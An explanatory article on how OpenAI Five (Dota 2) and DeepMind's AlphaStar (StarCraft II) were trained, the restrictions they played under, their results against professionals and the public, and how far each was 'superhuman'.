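# OpenAI Five and AlphaStar: why their leads in Dota 2 and StarCraft II went largely unchallenged, and what that says about decisive leads in AI

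## The two games, the two projects and what counts as superhuman

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are AI programs that learned to play two difficult competitive video games, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, built OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions in April 2019 under somewhat restricted rules. DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, built AlphaStar and announced in October 2019 that the program had reached Grandmaster, the highest league for ranked players on a regional StarCraft II server. Both results drew much attention, but few teams have since published anything comparable.

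OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are now often described as superhuman systems, each built by a single team, that nobody has replicated, but it is not obvious that this is right. Whether anyone has matched AlphaStar depends on what AlphaStar did, under which rules and against whom, and calling it "superhuman" doesn't specify any of these. If the description were entirely right, it would be surprising, because competitors in AI usually copy a published success. It would also be relevant to whether one AI project could pull away from all the others.

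### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Valve released Dota 2 in 2013. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the project, reports that an average of 500,000 to a million people were playing at any one time, and that the 2019 world championship had over $35 million in prize money. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main structure in the other base, the "ancient". Each player controls one character, a "hero", with its own abilities. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march constantly towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Killing creeps earns gold, which buys items that make a hero stronger. A game takes about 45 minutes. Before the game, the players choose their heroes from a pool, which held 117 when OpenAI wrote up its work. OpenAI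 Five could play 17 of them.

StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is played mainly one-on-one in competition. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), whose units and buildings work differently, and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research or an army. Spending heavily on workers brings in more resources later but leaves the player more vulnerable to an early attack. The game ends when one side has lost all its buildings, which can take from a few minutes to an hour. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the 24 January announcement introducing the program, compared the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best. Every plan loses to some other plan, so a player must send scouts to find out which one the opponent has chosen.

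Berner and colleagues call Dota 2 a real-time strategy (RTS) game, the usual name for games like StarCraft in which both sides build an economy and an army in real time. The more common label for Dota 2 is multiplayer online battle arena, or MOBA, which Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion* also uses. In a MOBA each player controls a single hero, whereas a StarCraft player commands hundreds of units. Berner and colleagues partly acknowledge the difference in a footnote, where they say that reaction time is the key measure of dexterity in Dota 2, while actions per minute matter most in "RTS games like Starcraft". A search for a second OpenAI Five should therefore include agents for other MOBAs and should not count a StarCraft agent as one.

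### Why these games, after Go

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go by combining neural networks with tree search, a method that explores many possible continuations before picking a move. Tree search needs a known position and a fast way to simulate what follows. Dota 2 and StarCraft II lack both. Each side sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings, so a program has to guess at the rest. The games are also slow to simulate. OpenAI (2018), in the post that introduced OpenAI Five, noted that one step of Dota's game logic takes milliseconds, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go engine. Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar used search while playing.

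The games are also much longer than board games and offer far more options at each moment. The counts below for chess, Go and Dota 2 come from Berner and colleagues. Those for StarCraft II come from the AlphaStar paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published in November 2019.

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 | StarCraft II |
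|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a game | about 80 | about 150 | about 20,000 | thousands |
| Options at each decision | about 35 | about 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 | about 10^26 |

The bottom row should be read with some caution, because an "option" in a video game is whatever the engineers decide to count as one, and the counts changed a lot. In 2018 OpenAI gave an average of about 1,000 valid actions per step for Dota, leaving out the continuous parts, and in 2019 it gave 8,000 to 80,000. The figure for StarCraft II was roughly 10^8 in 2017, when DeepMind described a point-and-click interface, and 10^26 two years later, when a single action could name any subset of the player's units, a target and the time of the next action. Both games still have many more options than Go, but these counts don't show that StarCraft is twenty-odd orders of magnitude harder than Dota.

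Long games and large numbers of options make learning from experience hard in different ways. When a game of 20,000 decisions ends in a loss, it is very hard to tell which decisions caused it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Having so many options also makes it hard to find a good plan by chance. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. Aircraft might be better still, but the program will use them badly at first and lose more often, so it learns to avoid them. It would have to hit on a precise sequence of thousands of steps by chance before aircraft helped it win more games.

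In 2017, superhuman play looked far off in both games. That year DeepMind and Blizzard opened StarCraft II to researchers. In the accompanying paper, *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) reported that even amateurs could beat the best StarCraft programs and that standard learning methods made no significant progress on the full game. When OpenAI (2019) announced its win over the Dota 2 world champions, it recalled that it had chosen the game because it wanted a problem existing methods could not solve, and that it had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms.

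### Three ways to learn a game

Both projects relied on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, with rewards for good outcomes. The program is a neural network that takes in what a player could observe and outputs a probability for each possible action. These probabilities may be random at first. As the network plays, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make actions that led to more reward than expected more likely. After enough repetitions, the network plays well, at least against the kind of opponent it faced in training.

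A reward for winning matches the true goal, but it gives the program only one piece of information per game. Engineers can add smaller rewards for collecting gold or killing an enemy hero, but the program may then learn to collect gold at the expense of winning. OpenAI tested a program rewarded only for winning or losing in a simplified version of Dota with one player on each side. OpenAI reported that this program learned about ten times more slowly and reached semi-professional level, below its best program for that format.

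Self-play is training in which a program plays against current or past copies of itself. This automatically supplies opponents of similar skill as the program progresses from beginner to expert. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) added that a program trained on a fixed set of examples can only be as good as those examples, whereas in self-play the examples improve along with the player. But a program can also repeat the same strategies without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program trained against a copy that always plays rock learns paper, the next version learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Playing against a mixture of older versions as well as the latest one helps, and both laboratories did some form of this. DeepMind found that this was not enough for StarCraft and added other agents whose only job was to find weaknesses.

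Imitation learning trains a program to predict the actions that humans took in recorded games. An algorithm corrects the program when it predicts wrongly, and winning or losing plays no part. AlphaStar began this way, using a public set of anonymous games, before moving on to reinforcement learning. DeepMind wrote in *AlphaStar* (2019), its Grandmaster announcement of 30 October, that without such prior knowledge there would be almost no chance of finding successful strategies in so large a space. OpenAI Five used no human games and started from random play, though its engineers wrote some of its routine decisions by hand, such as which items to buy. Repeating AlphaStar's approach would therefore require a large stock of human games as well as computers, while repeating OpenAI's would require mainly computers and a fast way to run Dota.

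### The two projects, 2017 to 2019

- August 2017: DeepMind and Blizzard release tools for research on StarCraft II. On 11 August an OpenAI program beats the former world champion Dendi at one-against-one Dota 2 on the main stage of The International, the game's world championship, as OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced the same day.
- 25 June 2018: OpenAI presents OpenAI Five, which plays the five-against-five game and has started to beat amateur teams.
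- 5 August 2018: OpenAI Five wins a best-of-three match against a team that OpenAI (2018) placed at the 99.95th percentile of players.
- Later in August 2018: it loses two games to top players at that year's championship, by the account in OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018).
- 19 December 2018: AlphaStar beats the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in private. DeepMind makes this public on 24 January 2019. MaNa wins a later exhibition game against a new version.
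- 13 April 2019: OpenAI Five beats the world champions, OG, 2–0. Two days later OpenAI retires it as a competitor, apart from a final public trial from 18 to 21 April.
- 30 October 2019: DeepMind announces that AlphaStar has reached Grandmaster with all three races.
- 13 December 2019: OpenAI publishes its full paper on OpenAI Five.

### Three senses of "superhuman"

The weakest sense of "superhuman" is that a program is rated above nearly all ranked players, though a few hundred people may still be better. A stronger sense is that it can beat champions in a match. That takes more skill, but a match is a handful of games, often against people who have never seen the program before and have had no time to look for its weaknesses.

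In the strongest sense, a superhuman program can reliably beat any human, including one who has studied it. Modern chess engines are a clear example. Anyone can buy one, and grandmasters can practise against it for years, but none of them expects to win a match against it.

OpenAI's one-against-one program of 2017 shows how much the last two senses of "superhuman" can differ. In the week of the championship it beat Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0 and SumaiL, whom OpenAI considered the best one-against-one player in the world, 6–0. SumaiL called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let people at the event try to beat the program however they liked, and over more than a thousand games they found three kinds of trick that worked. One was to lure wave after wave of creeps into chasing the player around the map until the program's defensive tower fell by attrition. Another was to buy two cheap items that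 made the player faster than the program at the very start, and use that advantage to get two quick kills. OpenAI described all this in the same post in which it called the result "superhuman". That was honest, since the program had beaten the champions, but readers can easily take the word to mean unbeatable. A month later a newsletter item, the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *OpenAI Bot Defeated The World's Best Dota 2 Player* (2017), said that no human player could beat the system, which was already known to be false.

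DeepMind was more careful with AlphaStar. It claimed Grandmaster level and a rating above 99.8% of ranked players, which is superhuman only in the weakest sense. The rating was relative to about 90,000 active players on the European server, so some 180 people on that server alone could have ranked above the program. In its October announcement, DeepMind used "superhuman" for its earlier programs at Go, chess and shogi, and quoted the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who had worked with the team, as saying that AlphaStar "doesn't feel superhuman". AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues point out that such games do not directly measure how well people could exploit the program if they met it repeatedly, which the strongest sense of "superhuman" would require.

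OpenAI also claimed the first AI to beat the world champions at an esport, and DeepMind the first to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. Neither claim implies that other systems couldn't do the same, and OpenAI at least seems to have expected its method to work on other games. Berner and colleagues hypothesised that it could solve any zero-sum game between two teams that can be simulated in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies.

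OpenAI, however, claimed more than DeepMind about its program's strength. Berner and colleagues wrote that the program had demonstrated "superhuman performance on a difficult task" by defeating OG. A win over champions supports the middle sense of "superhuman", and only for a version of Dota 2 with 17 heroes. They acknowledged that winning one showmatch does not prove a broad understanding of everything human players might try, and OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days that April largely to find out whether people could learn to beat it.

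## How OpenAI Five was trained and how well it played

OpenAI Five learned with an algorithm that predated the project. OpenAI found that running it at a much larger scale was enough, although making it run at that scale took most of the team's research effort. Judging the results requires knowing which parts of Dota 2 the program learned to play, which parts its engineers scripted by hand, and which parts they removed.

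### From the game to an action

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. Before each action, it received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, including the position and recent health of up to 189 units, the state of each hero's abilities and items, and a coarse map. It received these numbers instead of screen images because Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because rendering every frame of every training game would have required many times more computation.

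The numbers went into a neural network with about 159 million parameters, the values that training adjusts. One component, a long short-term memory (LSTM), held 84% of them. Unlike a simple network, which computes its output from the current input alone, an LSTM keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates it at each step by combining it with the new input. Training determines how much of the old state it keeps. In a game that hides most of the map, this memory lets a program act on events from a minute ago that are no longer visible.

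A separate copy of the network controlled each of the five heroes. The copies had the same parameters but separate memories, and part of each copy's input identified its hero. The rest of the input was almost identical across copies, because teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see. Each copy picked a type of action, such as moving, attacking or using a particular spell, and a target, which could be a visible unit or a square on a 9-by-9 grid.

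The design had no separate planner. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained another model on the network's internal state and found evidence that the program was planning towards subgoals minutes before it carried them out. In the first game against OG, for example, Berner and colleagues could predict from that state which enemy buildings each hero was likely to help destroy. This suggests planning but doesn't establish it, because the network, like an experienced spectator, might have predicted that a tower would fall without planning to destroy it.

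### Learning from rewards

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm its researchers had published in 2017. The network plays for a while with its current parameters, and one of its outputs estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than this estimate, and less likely when it leads to less. It also limits the size of each change, so that one lucky stretch of play doesn't alter the network's behaviour too much. Once the probability of an action has moved by more than a set fraction, 20% in this case, pushing it further in the same round no longer improves the objective that PPO maximizes.

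Later rewards count for less than immediate ones because each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues express this discounting as a horizon, H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between steps. With γ at 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. OpenAI lengthened it from one minute to fourteen over the course of training. When the team continued training a skilled agent with different horizons, it played better with longer ones, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. Many researchers had thought ordinary algorithms could not handle such long horizons.

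Most of the reward came from things other than winning. A win was worth 5 points to each hero, destroying a barracks 6, and dying cost a hero 1. Each unit of gold was worth 0.006, so 1,000 gold counted for 6 points before three adjustments:

- OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the two sides could not both profit from, say, peacefully collecting gold.
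- Every reward except the one for winning shrank by a factor of 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow so strong that late events would otherwise dominate the learning. After forty minutes, the factor is about 0.13.
- A setting called "team spirit", τ, mixed a hero's own reward with the team's average: final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. Low values made it clearer at first which hero's actions had earned the reward, while at 1 the heroes shared everything.

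Team members chose these rewards at the start, based on their familiarity with Dota 2, and changed them little afterwards. The rewards therefore included a fair amount of human knowledge about good play. In a small test of the five-a-side game with rewards only for winning and losing, the program still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, but it needed much more experience.

In self-play, the program faced its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. Each older version had a score that fell when the current version beat it. The program faced versions with higher scores more often, so it spent more time on opponents that were still hard to beat.

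Copies of one program can still settle into a narrow style, so OpenAI varied the training games to prevent this. It chose the heroes at random and varied their starting strength. It also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that early versions could not kill and therefore learned to avoid. When Roshan started a game nearly dead, the program could discover that killing it was worthwhile. OpenAI also varied the items each hero bought, sampling from what people buy for that hero. This was the only human game data OpenAI Five relied on. OpenAI estimated that by April 2019 the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself.

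### Surgery

Training lasted ten months, during which both the game and the network changed. Valve released new versions of Dota 2, which the program had to learn in order to play professionals on the current version. OpenAI also added items, actions and inputs, and doubled the size of the LSTM in August 2018. A network with different inputs or a different size needs a different set of parameters, which usually means restarting training from random play. OpenAI instead developed "surgery", a set of methods for transferring trained parameters to a changed network.

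Adding an input is the simplest case. Suppose one layer of the network computes y = Wx, where x is the list of inputs and W is a table of learned weights. To add three timers that show when certain monsters and bonuses will next appear, the engineers add three columns of zeros to W. The timers then have no effect on y, so the enlarged network plays exactly as the old one did. If the timers are useful, further training changes the zeros to better values.

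Doubling the size of the LSTM was harder, because an LSTM feeds its state back into itself. OpenAI set the new weights to small random values, as large as it could make them without noticeably weakening the program. Large random values would have disrupted what the network had already learned, and zeros would have left the new units identical to one another throughout training.

Changes to the available actions needed a different approach. In Dota 2 a player can pay to revive a dead hero immediately, and a hand-written rule originally decided when to do so. When OpenAI handed this decision to the network in every game at once, the network timed the purchases worse than the rule had, and the rest of its play began to adapt to the bad timing. The engineers learned to introduce such changes in a small share of training games, raise the share slowly to 100%, and go back if the program's rating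 fell.

Berner and colleagues count more than twenty surgeries. A companion paper, *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019), gives the number of major surgeries as 18 in one place and 20 in another. It also describes a way to automate some of the work by tracing which parameters each input affects. In a test on the network that played OG, Raiman and colleagues added 12 inputs for each hero and could transfer 98.68% of the parameters automatically.

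Surgery let OpenAI Five play OG on the then-current version of Dota 2, which OpenAI had switched to only eight days before the match. But the engineers could add parts to the network much more easily than they could remove them, so obsolete parts accumulated. For example, 128 parameters remained from an abandoned experiment with team spirit. A team member accidentally found that with these set to zero, the network won about 55% of its games against the original, and the team could not explain why.

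### Rerun

After the match with OG, OpenAI trained a second agent from random parameters to measure how much computation surgery had saved. This agent, "Rerun", used the final version of the game, network and code from the beginning. It needed about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, against about 770 for OpenAI Five up to the OG match. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. Both figures include only the computation that updated the network. Rerun eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

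Berner and colleagues are inconsistent about how long Rerun took. In their main text, they date it from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is less than four weeks, but also say it took two months. In an appendix, they give the end date as 12 July. The later date is almost certainly right, because it fits the two-month figure and the training schedule includes a change that began on day 42. Raiman and colleagues also give approximately two months in the surgery paper.

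OpenAI estimated that training without surgery would have taken 40 months, allowing two months for each of twenty major surgeries. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive, since they would have made fewer changes if each had taken two months. Rerun also showed a drawback of surgery. OpenAI Five had levelled off after ten months, but Rerun, trained from scratch, overtook it in two.

Rerun shows that the method could produce a program of this strength again, and that the first success did not depend on the particular sequence of changes and repairs made along the way. It is much weaker evidence that another team could do the same, because the same people ran it, with code and settings that had taken them the previous ten months to work out. Even so, they ran into a new problem with Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that an enemy can then pick up. As the agents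 began using it, their rating fell, and progress continued only when OpenAI repeated the experiment with the item banned. OpenAI Five had encountered the same item late in its training without such trouble.

Rerun's 98% win rate is also not a measure of its strength against people. Two programs trained the same way may share weaknesses, and OpenAI's list of major matches against humans ends in April 2019, before Rerun began.

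### A smaller game than Dota 2

OpenAI limited the program to 17 of the 117 heroes. It also left out three items and a bonus that let a player temporarily control several units at once, because supporting them would have added technical complexity. Hand-written rules controlled item purchases, the choice of which abilities to improve and which items to keep at hand, and the movement of the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. Berner and colleagues believed the program could eventually play better without these rules, but saw no reason to replace them once it was strong enough.

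The limit on heroes is the most serious of these restrictions, and OpenAI's evidence about it is mixed. In a small experiment on the early part of training, using a pool of 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed learning by only about 20%. Berner and colleagues hypothesised that a version of Rerun with 80 heroes would reach a similar level with about 20% more training, though they warned that the slowdown could grow later. But OpenAI had earlier tried to extend the main program to 25 heroes, and after several weeks of training it played the added heroes only at about the 95th percentile of players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match, and OpenAI did not have time to find out why. The attempt with 25 heroes seems the better guide to high-level play, because the experiment with 80 stopped while the program was still far below professional strength.

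A small pool also makes the draft, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes, much easier for a computer. There are 4,900,896 ways to pick two teams of five from 17 heroes. OpenAI had the program estimate its chance of winning with each, and a separate procedure used those estimates to choose the hero at each turn that gave the best result against the opponent's strongest replies. With 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10^16 combinations. In *OpenAI Finals*, a blog post written the day after the OG match, Irpan (2019) pointed out that this approach wouldn't work with a full pool, and that the program would have to learn how to draft.

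The draft can greatly affect a team's chance of winning. In the three games of 5 August 2018, OpenAI reported that the program estimated its chance of winning at 95% after the first draft and 76.2% after the second, and it won both games. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it, the estimate fell to 2.9%, and it lost. In the first game against OG, the program's estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice, and rose again after OG's second and third. Part of its advantage in that game therefore probably came from the draft. OG was choosing heroes for an unfamiliar version of Dota 2, which the program had trained on for months.

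The program also had advantages in seeing the game and reacting to it. It received everything visible to its team at every step, whereas a person has to move the view around the map and click on units to check their items. It could respond to a surprise after five to eight frames, or 217 milliseconds on average. People take about 250 milliseconds in simple laboratory tests and probably longer during a game. In June 2018 its reaction time had been 80 milliseconds, by OpenAI's estimate. Irpan, who had followed the earlier matches, thought that its play against OG looked like a person with very good mechanics. The version that played on 5 August 2018 may have had another advantage, since OpenAI's record of changes lists the removal of "cheating" observations on 18 August. This concern does not apply to the later matches, including the one against OG.

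### Matches against professionals

Berner and colleagues list OpenAI Five's major matches against strong human players. The results below leave out an internal event in June 2018.

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Four former professionals and another strong player | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 |
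| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

All five losses came in August 2018, in games that lasted more than 35 minutes. At that stage the program did best when it could win quickly. It relied on large early fights, and when these went badly it had no good way to recover. Until a few days before the first match at The International, each of its heroes had its own invulnerable courier, which kept bringing healing items to the front. Standard Dota 2 gave each team a single courier, which could be killed. OpenAI did not believe the switch caused the losses, and the program had already lost twice to Team Secret under the old rule. By October it could also win long games, and two of its three wins over Team Lithium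 took more than 48 minutes.

OpenAI attributed the improvement after August to eight times as much training computation. That was probably the largest factor, but the team also doubled the size of the LSTM three days after the second loss at The International and added inputs and actions throughout the autumn and winter. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the August version. This figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because both played on a release of Dota 2 that the August version had never trained on.

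The first game against OG was close for a while. The Register (2019) reported that OG led 19 to 16 in kills after 18 minutes. Around then, OpenAI Five killed three heroes in a row and estimated its chance of winning at 95%. It won the game in 38 minutes. The second game took less than 21 minutes.

Two games are not much evidence, since OpenAI Five would have had a one-in-four chance of winning both against an equally strong team. OG were the reigning champions, but Irpan noted that one ranking placed them only 11th in the world by then. He thought this hardly mattered, since earlier programs had gone from semi-professional to professional strength with more training and steady improvements. The private matches are stronger evidence, because from October onwards the program won all 12 of its listed games, against four professional teams. A program that won 78% of such games would still have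 about a one-in-twenty chance of winning 12 in a row, so the record supports a clear advantage over these teams but doesn't rule out that they could win fairly often.

### The Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI ran a public online trial called OpenAI Five Arena, in which 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against the program. The program won 7,215 games (99.4%) and lost 42 games to 29 teams.

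The percentage includes 3,140 abandoned games, which OpenAI counted as wins. People often left when they were losing, some of them right after a bad draft. Without these games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mixed the two counts, reporting the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate. If everyone had played to the end, the rate would probably have been between 99.0% and 99.4%, because most of the people who left were likely to lose anyway.

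It took 459 games and just over six hours for a human team to win. The team was Alpha Red, professionals from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. GamesBeat reported that the 115 people who won at least once had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500. The year before, OpenAI had placed a rating of 5,500 at the 99th percentile, so most of the wins came from very strong players. In 2017, ordinary players had found a simple trick that anyone could copy to beat the one-against-one program, but they did not find one for OpenAI Five. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the community had worked together to catalogue OpenAI Five's weaknesses and that nobody had found the easy exploits that hand-written bots suffer from.

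The human wins were also very unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten games, which is almost a quarter of the total. Luck can't plausibly explain this. One person spent nearly 30 hours playing in the Arena, apparently more than anyone else. Even if the team with ten wins had played for that long, at half an hour a game, it would have played about 60 games and won one in six, compared with one in a hundred for completed games overall. Its players were far better than the rest, or they had found a way of playing that the program handled badly, or both. Irpan had predicted before the Arena that somebody would find an unusual strategy that worked. Brockman's statement doesn't rule this out, since he claimed only that nobody had found an easy one.

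Irpan quotes Johan "N0tail" Sundstein of OG as saying after the match that his team would certainly win at least one of five further games, and that if they played 50, they would start winning "very very reliably". Sundstein thought the program had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, the part of the map that each side can see. He had just lost, which gave him some reason to say this, but one team's ten wins in the Arena make it more believable.

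OpenAI Five was therefore superhuman in the sense that it could beat champions in a match, but only in the 17-hero game, where it was also clearly stronger than nearly all human players. The evidence doesn't show even that second kind of superiority in the full game, since OpenAI's attempt to add heroes reached only the 95th percentile. The program also didn't show that it could reliably beat people who had studied it. Players had four days to study it in the Arena, some teams were winning by the end, and OpenAI retired it before OG or anyone else could play the 50 games that Sundstein had in mind.

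## How AlphaStar was trained and how well it played

AlphaStar learned from human games as well as from self-play, and DeepMind kept pulling it back towards human play throughout its training.

DeepMind used the name AlphaStar for two different programs. One beat two professionals in private in December 2018, with loose limits on its speed and a wider view of the map than a person has. The other reached Grandmaster in 2019 under stricter rules, but it played whoever it was matched with on the ladder, the game's system of ranked online matches. DeepMind never reported a match in which either program beat top professionals on fair terms, though it is easy to get that impression by combining the two results.

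### Imitating human players

The final version of AlphaStar received an overview map and a list of the units it could see, with their properties. It then chose a type of action, which of its units would carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate network for each race on 971,000 recorded games by players with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 3,500, which put them in the top 22% of StarCraft II players.

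Players in similar positions often act differently because they have different plans, so the engineers attached a summary of the player's strategy, called z, to each recorded game. It listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. With z as an extra input, the network could learn many distinct strategies instead of their average. The engineers blanked out z in 10% of cases so that the network could also play without it.

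DeepMind then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This raised their win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96% when both sides played Protoss. At this stage, trained only to imitate human play, the three networks had an average rating of 3,699 on the ladder, above 84% of ranked players but still far below professionals.

### Reinforcement learning that stays close to human play

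DeepMind then improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss, and a win after an hour counted as much as a win after five minutes. OpenAI had guided its program with hand-chosen rewards for things like gold and kills, while AlphaStar got most of its guidance from human games.

Throughout training, the program received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The program could still depart from human play, but only where this won enough extra games to outweigh the penalty.

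In some games the program also received the z of a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following it. For the opening, this reward depended on how many changes it would take to turn the program's list of units and buildings into the human player's. If that player had built aircraft, the program earned some reward for building them even while it was bad at using them, so it got practice with them.

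The learning algorithm also had to cope with out-of-date games. Thousands of games ran at once, and by the time they reached the computers that updated the network, the network had already changed. With so many options at each step, the new network would rarely have made the same long series of choices as the old one. AlphaStar partly corrected for this by giving less weight to actions that the new network was less likely to take. It also used a new rule, the upgoing policy update, to calculate the return G that an action gets credit for:

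- G(t) = r(t) + G(t+1), if the next action was at least as good as the program's average;
- G(t) = r(t) + V(t+1), if the next action was worse.

Here r is the reward and V is the program's estimate of how the game stood just before the next action. Suppose AlphaStar attacks well, then walks its army into a trap and loses. The rule stops counting at the blunder, so the attack still gets credit for the good position it produced. In tests against fixed opponents, adding this rule raised the average win rate from 73% to 82%. A simpler change, letting the part of the program that estimated V also use what the opponent saw during training, mattered more. Without it, the win rate in the same kind of test was only 22%.

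### The league

DeepMind used league training to address the rock-paper-scissors problem in self-play. Twelve networks trained at once for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips, and from time to time the system saved a frozen copy of each as a permanent opponent. By the end it had saved almost 900 of these copies, which Vinyals and colleagues call players.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
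|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 (one per race) | Current main agents in 35% of games; all past players in 50%; in 15%, past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 (one per race) | Main agents, current or past | Each time a copy joins the league |
| League exploiters | 6 (two per race) | All past players | 25% chance each time a copy joins the league |

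DeepMind wanted to put the main agents on the ladder, and they had to do well against all opponents. A main exploiter only had to beat the current main agents, and a crude trick was enough. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from the imitation network. The main agents then had to learn to beat the copy while the exploiter looked for another trick. If an exploiter was winning less than 20% of its games, it practised against older, weaker main agents.

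League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. These exploiters could be quite fragile, because no main exploiter was trained to beat them.

The results suggest this worked much as intended. The main exploiters' ratings fell over the course of training, probably because the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find. Vinyals and colleagues also looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles with at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. The newer main agents were mostly just better than the older ones.

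But an exploiter can find only the weaknesses that a network starting from human-like play can learn to exploit in its training time. People may find others, and the league gives no evidence of how many remain.

### How the league chose opponents

Most of AlphaStar's games would have been wasted if it had played all past players equally often, because it already beat many of them nearly every time. The league therefore used a rule called prioritized fictitious self-play. For an agent A, the probability of facing a player B was:

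P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / sum of f(P[A beats C]) over all candidates C

The usual choice of f was f(x) = (1 − x)^p. An opponent that A always beats has x = 1 and a weight of zero, so A never plays it. A larger p concentrates A's games on the hardest opponents.

Suppose A beats three candidates 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by 0.90 gives the shares in the third column.

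| A's chance of winning | Share with p = 1 | Share with p = 2 | Share with f(x) = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The last column shows an alternative that favours opponents near A's own level. The league used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, since an agent learns little from opponents it always loses to.

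The rule matters most when a dangerous opponent is rare. In a hypothetical league, player A has 100 opponents. It beats 99 of them 90% of the time, but beats the other, an exploiter, only 20% of the time. If A chose opponents at random, it would meet the exploiter in 1% of games and could almost ignore it. With p = 2, it meets the exploiter in 39% of games until it learns a defence.

### Which parts of the training mattered

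Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this method by removing them one at a time. To save computation, they trained for much less time, used only Protoss mirror matches on one map, and left out exploiters except when testing the league itself. They measured strength in Elo, a rating in which a larger gap means the higher-rated player is more likely to win. A bot that never acts had a rating of 0, the game's "very easy" bot 418 and its elite bot 603.

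| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for leaving human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus z | 1,540 |

Without human games, the program was worse than the very easy bot. More surprisingly, when human games supplied only the starting point, reinforcement learning added just 84 points to imitation. The penalty then added another 380. AlphaStar needed human games throughout its training.

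The training in this test was short, whereas OpenAI Five trained for ten months, so the test doesn't show that learning StarCraft from scratch is impossible. DeepMind's statement that there would be almost no chance of success without prior knowledge may well be true, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

The exploiters helped too. A league of main agents alone reached 1,540 Elo. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The researchers also measured how well a whole league holds up when its opponents can pick the best mix of players against it. That score rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters, and to 62% with both kinds.

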